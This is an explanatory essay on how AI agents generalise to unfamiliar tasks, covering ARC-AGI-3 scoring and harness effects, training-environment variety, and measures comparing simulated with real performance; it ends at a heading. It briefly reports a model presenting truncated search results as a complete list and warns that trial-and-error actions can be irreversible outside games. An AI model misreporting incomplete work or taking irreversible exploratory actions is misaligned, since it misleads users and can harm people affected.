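*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test in which most of the work is finding out how each game works. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The models are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win it.

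The designers also removed clues that a player might recognise from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue aims. Even the games' informal names are secret, because a name could give away the goal. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

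To avoid near-duplicate games, the designers compare solutions. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game without having seen it before, not that a typical person would solve them all.

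The score rewards learning with few actions. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. In practice the foundation stops the agent after five times the human figure. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number.

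An agent that completes the first three levels of a five-level game, using twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%, although it has finished 60% of the levels. An agent with a very low score may therefore have made some progress.

### Why most of the games are private

The test has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The foundation learned from its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, that keeping the answers secret is not enough. Those tests used coloured grid puzzles, and the private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning.

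The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' numbering of colours, with green as 3 and magenta as 6. The prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the numbering.

ARC-AGI-3 uses private games that differ in kind from the public ones, with mostly different mechanics and harder combinations. This is a better safeguard than secrecy alone, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of home-made puzzle games in the same style. The model would then face new games of a familiar type. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it on its official leaderboard, which is difficult because developers seldom disclose what they trained on.

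### From half a per cent to 62.7%

At the test's release in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* recorded no progress in the next models. The scores then rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* document. All of these results come from the semi-private games and from ARC Prize's own minimal set-up:

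| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release, March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Some of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder noted in July that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's gain. It said that specially labelled data and reinforcement learning were plausible causes, and that independent tests suggested a narrower improvement.

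Astra's play is hard to attribute to memorised solutions, though, because the games were private and it had to work out each one. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. Using a second harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. The claim by Togelius and colleagues that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games also no longer holds for games of this kind.

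### One model, two scores

On the day it published Astra's score of 62.7%, ARC Prize also gave the same model a score of 99.9% on the same games, using a different harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Only the notes the model chooses to keep carry over from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so they fit in the context window.

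| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the fairest comparison is between scores in the same row. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to OpenAI's added 36 points. Astra did better in OpenAI's harness with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

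The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI's own harness let it keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

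Whether a better harness counts as cheating depends on what it adds. The ARC Prize Foundation tested one from Duke University, whose designers had worked with a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The first result owes much to the designers' understanding of what such games require, which did not help in the second game.

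Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers warned that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. But the Provider Adapter features that ARC Prize describes manage memory and give no hints about the games, and the improvement appeared on games that OpenAI's engineers were not supposed to have seen. People in the human tests also remembered their earlier moves without having to write them down, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they played under.

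ARC Prize still has good reason to keep the Standard harness. It believes a future AGI should be able to manage with a minimal interface, and using the same interface for every company allows a fair comparison. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is unfair because the scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

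For someone who wants to use Astra, the more useful score is the one from a harness that resembles their own. Astra will perform below 99.9% in software that discards its reasoning, though 62.7% understates what the network can work out. Besides memory, harnesses can differ in how they present the ARC-AGI-3 grid to a model, which the test's rules do not specify. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists several options, including a picture, a table of symbols, a summary of the objects and a record of what changed.

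### What unfamiliar games still leave out

One objection is that these games are new only in their content. By the six-question inventory, an ARC-AGI-3 game is about as narrow as CoinRun. It has at most seven kinds of action, no consequences beyond the grid and no other people, whereas EVE Online has thousands of players. Its goal is hidden but fixed, and the game detects when the player has reached it. AI GameStore games last two minutes, use only the keyboard and keep a running score. ARC Prize acknowledges that its own games have closed-ended mechanics and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

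The designers say they left these things out on purpose. A model that runs a simulated shop well may have worked out how the shop operates, or it may be repeating what it has read about shops. In a world with no familiar objects or words, it has much less to repeat. *DiG-bench* (2026), another test built on games with undisclosed rules, shows how an evaluator can separate learning a game's rules from playing by them. In one of its games, Gemini beat seven of the eight levels when the researchers supplied the rules, and two when it had to discover them. The researchers ran each condition once, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that finding the rules was the main obstacle. An ordinary score would not have shown this.

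The reply justifies the design, but it also limits the conclusion to learning how a small, consistent world works. The evidence that Astra can do this is strong. Failing to finish even one of the 55 semi-private games would have lowered its score by roughly half a point or more, so a score of 99.9% means that it finished practically all of them. Because the claim is about new games, the bound from the held-out tests applies with n = 55, which means Astra would fail to finish at most about 5% of further games. The true limit is somewhat looser, since 99.9% was the best of six runs at different settings. The bound also covers only games made by the same designers and selected in the same way, so it does not apply to work in a company's accounts department, even if training on games turns out to improve office work.

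These tests reward trying an action to see what it does, a habit that could do harm elsewhere. As *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) puts it, actions "both reveal and change an environment". In ARC-AGI-3, it is sensible to press a key to find out what it does, because the worst result is a lost level that the player can restart. In a payment system, the same experiment might send somebody's money to the wrong account. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that taking fewer actions exposes an agent to fewer hazards, which is probably true on average. But the score counts every action equally, so an agent that learned a world in very few steps could get full marks even if one of those steps was irreversible.

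## Widening the training environment

When an agent does worse on unseen levels or games than on the ones it trained on, the usual remedy is more variety in training. Sometimes more levels of the same kind are enough, as they were on Procgen. But agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels still didn't try to get the coin when researchers moved it, because its position had never varied in training. A developer therefore has to choose what to vary as well as how much.

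Researchers who trained robots and game-playing agents faced this choice years before anyone trained language models to use tools. They developed several methods, and some of the same ideas now appear in work on language models.

### Randomising the simulator

Engineers usually train robots in a simulator first, but simulators are never quite accurate. A simulated table may have slightly too much friction, and a policy trained on it can come to depend on that error. Domain randomisation replaces the single simulator with a great many different ones, all of them somewhat wrong:

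1. List the features that the simulator might get wrong, such as the mass of an object, the friction of a surface, the lighting and the colours.
2. Choose a range for each feature, wide enough to include the real value.
3. At the start of every episode, draw a value for each feature at random and run the simulator with those values.
4. Train one policy across all the episodes, without telling it which values it has.
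5. Run that policy on the real machine.

Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ R(π, ξ) ]

where ξ is the list of values drawn for an episode and R is the return. The real world should then be one more draw from a familiar range, or close to it.

Tobin and colleagues named the method in 2017. They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated pictures with random textures, lights and camera positions. The pictures did not look realistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The experiment tested only how the network handled changes in appearance, since it did not have to act.

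In 2018, Peng and colleagues, also at Berkeley and OpenAI, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target while randomising the physical properties of both the arm and the puck between episodes. They gave the policy a memory, which is important for adapting to these changes. Suppose the puck needs a push of strength 2 on a slippery table and 6 on a sticky one. A policy without a memory may settle on 4, which is wrong for both tables. With a memory, it can push once and, if the puck slides too far, push more gently next time.

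The ranges in step 2 are hard to choose. Ranges that are too narrow may leave out the real value, and ranges that are too wide may make the task too difficult to learn. For a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, OpenAI began with a single simulator and widened each range only when the hand performed well at the edge of that range. The real hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts, and in about 20% when the cube was as scrambled as possible.

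Domain randomisation protects only against errors in the features an engineer chooses to vary. Varying friction, mass and colour does not prepare a robot for a loose cable that catches on its wrist. The task also stays the same throughout, so the agent gets no practice at pursuing a different goal.

### Choosing among XLand's games

XLand varied the goals. Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind could generate an enormous number of games, but an agent would have learned little from most of them. It would win some without trying and could make no progress at all in others. They therefore filtered the games during training:

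1. A program proposes a task.
2. The current agent plays it several times, and so does a crude control policy.
3. The task enters training only if the agent seldom scores very highly, usually beats the control policy, and the control policy does badly.

The thresholds for "seldom" and "usually" changed during training. As the agent improved, tasks that had passed the filter became too easy and dropped out, so the agent always had something to learn. DeepMind trained five generations of agents, and each agent in the last generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks.

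The tests used tasks kept out of training, including hand-made games such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. High scores on a few easy games can hide complete failure in others when scores are averaged. The researchers therefore compared the agent's score on each task with the best score any of their agents was known to achieve, and looked at how these results were spread across tasks. DeepMind reported that the last generation earned at least some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a person.

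Earning some reward is a much lower standard than playing well, but it is still good evidence that the agents could make some progress toward goals they had never pursued, at least in worlds with the usual controls and physics.

### Choosing levels by regret

The XLand filter relies on several thresholds that somebody has to set or tune. Regret, the gap between an agent's return and the best possible one, offers a more principled way to choose. On a level ℓ it is:

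regret(π, ℓ) = max over π′ of R(π′, ℓ) − R(π, ℓ)

Consider a CoinRun agent that always runs to the right, and two levels that a generator might build for it:

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pit too wide for the character to jump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin on a ledge to the left of the start | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent can learn nothing from the impossible pit, so choosing levels by regret correctly gives it no weight, whereas choosing them by lowest score would treat it as equal to the ledge. Regret is also zero on an ordinary course with the coin at the far right, because the agent already collects the full 10 points. Of these levels, only the ledge is worth practising. Once the agent has learned to look for coins, its regret there falls to zero too, and the generator has to find a different level.

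Nobody usually knows the best possible return on a new level. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, from Berkeley and Google, estimated it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. A generator builds a level, both agents play it, and the generator's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's. The generator therefore gains nothing from levels that neither agent can finish, or that both finish easily. If training settles into an equilibrium, the first agent ends up with the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible:

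min over π of max over ℓ of regret(π, ℓ)

In practice, training may never reach that equilibrium. The estimate also fails when both agents have the same weakness. If neither of them ever looks left, the estimated regret on the ledge level is zero.

When few training levels have a moved coin, ordinary training does little to correct an agent that always goes right. Training that prioritises high-regret levels would keep returning to those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a similar experiment in small grid worlds, where agents trained by domain randomisation learned the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

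Later methods mostly changed where the levels come from. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe one method that replays old levels the agent seems likely to learn from, and another that makes small edits to old levels to produce harder ones. They also cite researchers who found that such methods can keep choosing similar levels, and who therefore added a measure of distance between levels.

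These methods can only choose levels that their generator can build. CoinRun's generator could put the coin on a ledge if someone changed a few lines of code, but it could never produce a customer who lies about a refund, however high the regret would be.

### What an agent loses while it trains

Unlike CoinRun agents, which start with no abilities to lose, language models start with broad abilities that reinforcement learning in one environment can damage. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Most of the researchers were at Meta, with others from Northwestern University, Ohio State University and the University of Pennsylvania.

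They used four text environments. In WebShop, an agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck. ALFWorld sets household chores, and SciWorld sets similar but harder tasks in a laboratory. The researchers trained an agent on one of these and tested it on the other three, repeating every run three times. All the agents came from the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had first studied sample runs from every environment except Sokoban. Success rates, in per cent, were as follows, with each agent's own training environment in bold:

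| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All twelve outside scores fell. The average loss was largest after training on ALFWorld, at 6.7 percentage points, and smallest after SciWorld, at 2.2. Agents trained on box-pushing kept more of their skill in the laboratory than agents trained on household chores, although the chores look much more like laboratory work. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and similarity of subject are not the main influences on these losses.

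They suggest two others: how much the agent has to read at each step and how difficult the planning is. They measure the first in characters, with ALFWorld averaging about 1,600 and each of the other environments about 3,000. They measure the second by the number of steps an attempt takes, which is lowest in WebShop. SciWorld and Sokoban, the two environments that did the least damage, are fairly high on both measures.

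With only four environments, many other explanations would fit just as well. The measure of planning is also questionable because it counts a failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum, so an environment where the model often fails will appear to need long plans. Ranking the four by average length gives the same order as ranking them by how often the starting model failed, so the result may just reflect the environments' difficulty.

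A rival explanation is that agents forget more when they learn more. This would fit the ALFWorld results, which showed both the biggest improvement and the worst losses. Liu and colleagues tested it by training an agent on Sokoban for twice as long, until the agent's success rate had risen by 68 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's had. The Sokoban agent still did better on outside tests, so the amount learned cannot fully explain the losses.

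The sample runs that the model studied before training also affected which skills it kept. After training on Sokoban, agents that had studied the samples fell from 38.3% to 34.0% on WebShop, while those that had not fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But the samples did not include Sokoban. After training on WebShop, agents that had studied the samples fell from 14.1% to 9.0% on Sokoban, while those that had not stayed at about 12.5%. Studying samples seems to protect the skills they cover but weaken others somewhat, which is a problem for a developer who doesn't know where the agent will work.

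Letting the agent reason in writing before it acts also helped it keep its skills outside the training environment. Without this reasoning, training on Sokoban raised the agent's Sokoban score by 61 points instead of 36, but it scored only 9.2% on ALFWorld, less than half the score of the agent that reasoned. Choosing between the two by Sokoban score would therefore have favored the agent that did worse on ALFWorld.

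### Noise that helps and noise that hurts

Liu and colleagues tested whether the amount of information matters by applying domain randomisation to text. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to the agent's observations, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. They did not change the tasks, actions or rewards.

Among the fifteen comparisons, the added text improved the outside score in eleven, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The largest gain from the prepared model came after training on WebShop, where success on ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8%. That was the only one of the fifteen scores to end above its starting point. The added text mostly reduced the damage of narrow training and gave the agents little new ability, but it is useful because it takes almost no effort to add.

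Noise in training can also make an agent worse, even when the noise matches the conditions it will face. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) call this *The Indoor-Training Effect*, after the idea that someone might play tennis better in the wind after learning indoors. They added noise to the effects of each action in Atari games such as Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They trained one agent with the noise and another without it, then tested both with it. Across 60 variations of the games, the agent trained without noise did better in many cases.

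This result counts against the usual advice to make training resemble deployment as closely as possible. The researchers explain it by the situations the agents had explored. When both agents had explored much the same situations, the one trained in the quiet game tended to do better, perhaps because the effects of its actions were clearer there. Training with noise tended to work better when the noise forced agents into situations that never arose in the quiet game.

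The experiments are compatible because they put the noise in different places. Liu and colleagues added details that an agent could learn to ignore, and every action still had its normal effect. Bono and colleagues made the effects of actions unreliable and therefore harder to learn. Atari agents trained from scratch are also very different from language models. A developer can test whether a proposed randomisation helps by training one agent with it and one without, then comparing them under the conditions of use.

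### When more environments make an agent worse

A developer can also add more environments instead of adding noise to one. Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation tested this in August 2026 with a pool of 200 small puzzles and games, including Sudoku, poker, mazes and circuit diagrams, which the agents had to read from images. The researchers chose 30 environments at random and kept them out of training.

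Their main comparison gave every agent 7,680 training samples in total. An agent trained on all 170 remaining environments therefore got about 45 samples from each, and an agent trained on 30 got 256. The results on the held-out environments, for a model with 4 billion parameters, were:

| Training environments | Tasks with one answer (success, %) | Tasks with many steps (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
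| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 with the most varied descriptions | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| 30 with the most varied code | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| 30 chosen by the abilities they need | 21.0 | 12.2 |

On tasks with many steps, which are closest to what most people want from an agent, training on all 170 environments gave slightly worse results than no training.

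Because 45 samples may be too few to learn anything, the researchers ran another experiment in which each environment added 256 samples to the total. Success on held-out environments rose to 36.4% with 60 training environments, then fell to 23.6% with 160. In a direct comparison, training on all 170 environments also worked less well than training on the 30 chosen ones, despite using nearly six times as much data.

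The successful choice of 30 began with records of two models attempting each environment. Another model, GPT-5, divided these attempts into small abilities, such as identifying where a target is, and merged the duplicates until 72 important ones remained. The method then built up the training set one environment at a time, always adding the one with the highest gain:

gain = new abilities covered − similarity to environments already chosen − conflict with them

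The conflict term compares gradients, the directions in which training on each environment would change the network. If two environments would change it in opposite directions, training on one undoes some of what the network learned from the other. Leaving out this term cut the score on tasks with many steps from 12.2 to 6.8, so conflict seems to be a large part of the problem.

Images made the interference much worse. When the researchers trained one model on six environments together, its average score was 10.7% lower than the average for six separately trained specialists. When the same environments were presented as text, the difference was only 1.3%. A developer whose agent works entirely in text may therefore be able to add many more environments before interference becomes a serious problem.

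The held-out test was less independent than it looks, because the researchers drew up their list of abilities from all 200 environments, including the 30 they held out, and then chose a training set that covered the list. They therefore had some advance knowledge of what the test would require, which a developer preparing for unknown work would not have. This does not affect the finding that training on 170 environments did poorly, because that involved no selection. The benefits were also small on three general tests of reasoning about images, where even the best-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter model improved by only about a point.

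Zhang and colleagues found a comparable decline with AutoEnv, the collection of environments with unusual rules. A learning method that added about 8 points on six environments added only about 3 when they applied it to all 36. The methods they tested rewrote an agent's instructions or code without changing its network, so conflicting gradients cannot explain the decline. Different environments seem to need different learning methods, since choosing a method for each environment improved the results considerably.

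### Four kinds of coding problem

The training budget can also go to several kinds of problem in one subject. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues compared the alternatives in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (March 2026). They work at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Meta.

A language model wrote the problems, which came in four kinds. They are easiest to understand with a trivial program that doubles a number:

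- *Induction:* the agent sees that 2 gives 4 and 5 gives 10, and has to write the program.
- *Deduction:* it sees the program and the input 9, and has to predict 18.
- *Abduction:* it sees the program and the output 14, and has to find an input that produces it.
- *Fuzzing:* it sees the program and a claim, for example that the result is always larger than the input, and has to find a case that breaks the claim, such as 0.

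One set of agents trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another on 5,000 problems of each of four kinds. Both sets then took tests in programming and mathematics. The agents trained on four kinds did clearly better at mathematics, which neither set had trained on. In programming, they were slightly less likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. They also did better at mathematics, and were more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts, than agents trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests.

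Increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little further improvement, and the researchers suspected that the limit was variety or structure rather than quantity. The success of the four-kind set, which was smaller than either set of real problems, supports that suspicion. The range was still narrow by the standards of the six-question inventory, because every problem concerned a short program and had an answer that a computer could check.

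The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. In a separate experiment, agents trained on 3,036 problems that were all easy, all medium or all hard. Agents trained on easy problems improved quickly at first, but those trained on medium problems did as well or better overall and had an advantage on harder test problems. Agents trained only on hard problems learned slowly.

The training algorithm explains much of this. In the versions that most of these studies use, the agent attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. When an agent solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success and one failure is

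1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

For a problem that the agent solves either 1% or 99% of the time, this is about 15%, so most of the computing is wasted. For a problem it solves 20% of the time, this is about 97%. XLand's filter and the regret methods avoid the same waste in different ways.

Zhu and colleagues changed the difficulty of training gradually. Their agents began with small puzzles and written descriptions of the images, then moved on to larger puzzles. Each time the agents mastered the largest puzzles, they received less written help. With the 30 chosen environments, this raised the held-out score on tasks with many steps from 12.2 to 16.8.

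### A detailed simulated company

A well-funded developer might build one large, realistic workplace instead of many puzzles. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) did this and report the results in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*. They all work for Surge AI, which supplies data and training environments to AI developers.

Corecraft is a fictional shop that sells computer parts. An agent works in its customer support, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products, warranties and policies. Like real records, these include missing entries and conflicting dates. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. The search tool returned ten results, its maximum, going back only to 18 November, and the model reported them as the complete list. The search tool in a simpler environment might have returned every order at once, which would have made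 this mistake impossible.

Experts wrote a list of requirements for each task, and another language model checked the agent's answer against it. During training, the reward was the share of requirements met. In the test, an answer passed only if it met all of them. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, once through 1,000 tasks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
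| 150 held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple (single tool calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The last four rows matter most because an agent that has overfitted to an environment can still score well on tasks held out from it, as Surge AI warns in another of its reports.

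Toolathlon is the most impressive of the outside tests, because it includes jobs such as managing servers and grading students' assignments. The agent also became more reliable there, completing 19 of the 108 tasks in all three attempts after training, compared with 10 before.

Two differences may explain why Corecraft improved outside scores when every environment in the Meta table lowered them. GLM 4.6 is more than forty times the size of the Llama model, which may make it less likely to forget. The Corecraft tests were also closer to what the agent had practised, since all of them involve calling software tools in the same way, whereas Liu and colleagues trained an agent to push boxes and then tested it on shopping.

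Mehta and colleagues believe that realism contributed, together with varied tasks and expert marking. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of these factors, because they trained one model on one version of the shop. Corecraft was also full of information and difficult for the model, the two properties that Liu and colleagues consider important, so an equally complicated but completely unrealistic company might have worked just as well. Mehta and colleagues list comparisons with synthetic tasks and simpler records as future work. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells ready-made environments and detailed ones are expensive to produce.

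### From Diplomacy to customer support

If realism is unnecessary, a good game might prepare an agent for office work. In *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, Duffy (2026) claims to have seen this happen. The game was Diplomacy, in which players negotiate, make alliances and break them during the First World War. After training on thousands of rounds, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model improved by more than 10% on other games, including Hanabi and Wordle. Duffy reports that it also did better on Tau2, a test of customer support, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial maintenance. He thinks Diplomacy develops an agent's ability to keep track of a situation, adjust to changing priorities and communicate, all of which are useful in customer support.

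This claim is plausible, but the public evidence is thin. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* describes what appears to be the same training run, on the same model. The agent always played France, against six copies of another language model. The run stopped after 25 of a planned 240 updates and included no held-out test, so the published figures show only that the agent got better at the game it was practising. The company may have tested the model separately on customer support. To judge the claim, a reader would need the scores from any such test, the number of repeated runs, and a comparison with a model that had the same amount of training on something else.

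That comparison matters because the skill that transferred may have had little to do with diplomacy. The agent played by using 12 software tools to send messages, keep a diary and submit orders, and it lost points for badly formed commands. Customer-support tests also require an agent to use tools correctly over a long conversation. Training on a bookkeeping exercise with the same tools might have produced the same improvement.

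Duffy is the chief executive of Good Start Labs, which makes training data from games and so has an interest in showing that games improve other skills. Every, which published his article, shares that interest. The company began as a project inside Every, which remains an investor, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025). The result may still be true, but these interests are a good reason to wait for someone else to repeat it.

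### Number, kind, realism and difficulty

The case for adding different *kinds* of environment is stronger than the case for adding more of them. Sancaktar and colleagues got better results in mathematics by dividing a fixed budget among four kinds of problem, and Zhu and colleagues did better with 30 well-chosen environments than with 170. Both studies used small models, however, so their figures may not be general limits. A leading laboratory with a much larger model and budget might still gain from its thousandth environment. XLand's agents encountered millions of tasks, but these shared one set of controls and one kind of physics, which probably reduced the conflict between them.

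A developer should distinguish kinds of environment by what the agent has to do in them. In the Beijing experiments, the sets of environments with the most varied descriptions were among the least useful, probably because tasks with quite different descriptions can require the same few operations.

It is still unclear whether realism helps, and the answer probably depends on how much the developer knows about the agent's future work. If the agent will handle refunds for a particular shop, a faithful copy of that shop's tools and policies lets it practice with what it will use, so the copy is worth building whether or not the skills transfer elsewhere. If the agent's future work is unknown, realism in one setting has no such advantage, and the box-pushing puzzle preserved outside skills better than the more lifelike household did.

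These studies agree most about difficulty. Agents learn best from tasks that they sometimes manage and sometimes fail. Which tasks those are changes as the agents improve, so a fixed set of environments gradually loses its value. But this finding concerns how efficiently an agent learns. Even a perfectly adjusted series of mazes contains only mazes, so the finding does not count against Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, which holds that few environments lead to general ability.

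Whatever a developer adds, they should test the agent both before and after training, and the test should include whole environments kept out of training. The starting scores are easy to forget because nobody plans to use the untrained agent, but they are needed to detect a decline. A tester who checked the ALFWorld agent only on new household chores would have seen its success rise from 22% to 83%, but missed that its success in the laboratory had fallen by almost half.

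## Checking whether a simulated score predicts real performance

The laboratory where the ALFWorld agent's success fell by almost half is a text game, so neither of its scores there shows how it would do in a real laboratory. Holding out whole environments doesn't solve this if they are simulated too. To rely on simulated scores, an evaluator has to run some agents in both the simulation and the real world and compare the results.

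### Paired runs

The procedure is simple, though the real half of it is slow:

1. Choose several agents that differ in ability.
2. Build simulated copies of some real tasks, with the same starting positions, goals and scoring rules.
3. Run every agent on both versions, with no further training in between.
4. Plot each agent as one point, with its simulated score on one axis and its real score on the other, and measure how well the two agree.

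Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argue that it is better to judge a simulator by whether the agents that do better in it also do better in reality, rather than by how realistic it looks. A crude simulator is still useful if it meets that standard.

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If xᵢ is agent i's simulated score, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the agents, then

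r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The correlation coefficient r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Adding 20 points to every simulated score leaves r unchanged, so a high correlation does not mean the simulated and real scores are equal.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks and there are n agents without ties,

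ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Robotics researchers often add a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which gives more weight to ranking mistakes between agents whose real scores are further apart. Each agent's violation is the largest difference in real score between it and any agent that the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it. MMRV is the average of these violations over all the agents, so it is zero for a perfect ranking.

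### Five agents with the right average

Suppose five invented agents have these success rates:

| Agent | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% |
| D | 50% | 80% |
| E | 40% | 70% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

The simulated and real averages are equal, so comparing only those would not reveal how badly the simulator ranks the agents. Agent A is the best in the simulator but second worst in reality. The squared rank differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. Pearson's r is also −0.6, and MMRV is 32 percentage points. A buyer who chose A for its simulated score would get an agent that succeeds half the time, when D succeeds 80% of the time.

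### Too few agents, or agents too alike

The sample size for a correlation between simulated and real scores is the number of agents. Running more episodes per agent makes each score more accurate but doesn't increase the sample size. If the two scores are unrelated, a test with five agents will give a correlation above 0.88 or below −0.88 about one time in twenty. A simulator that ranked agents at random would get the order exactly right one time in six with three agents and one time in 120 with five.

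Real tests can also misrank agents of similar ability. If two agents have true success rates of 60% and 55%, and each makes 45 real attempts, the weaker one will come out ahead more than a quarter of the time. A correct simulated ranking may then appear wrong. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two robot policies in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the policies' real success rates were 40% and 35%, but the 35% policy led by 36 points in simulation, so even a large simulated lead can correspond to no real one.

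Including one agent that is obviously worse than the others can make the correlation nearly meaningless. Suppose four agents score 70, 72, 74 and 76 in simulation and 56, 52, 54 and 50 in reality, and a fifth scores 20 and 10. Pearson's r for all five is 0.98, but without the fifth it is −0.8. Spearman's ρ for all five is only 0.1 because the full ranking is poor. MMRV is 4 points, so choosing wrongly among the good agents would lose little real performance. With real data, *AnyRank* (2026) reports a high overall correlation between earlier test results and real performance that depended on including one policy. The same results were a poor guide to the order of the others.

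### The robot that slid along walls

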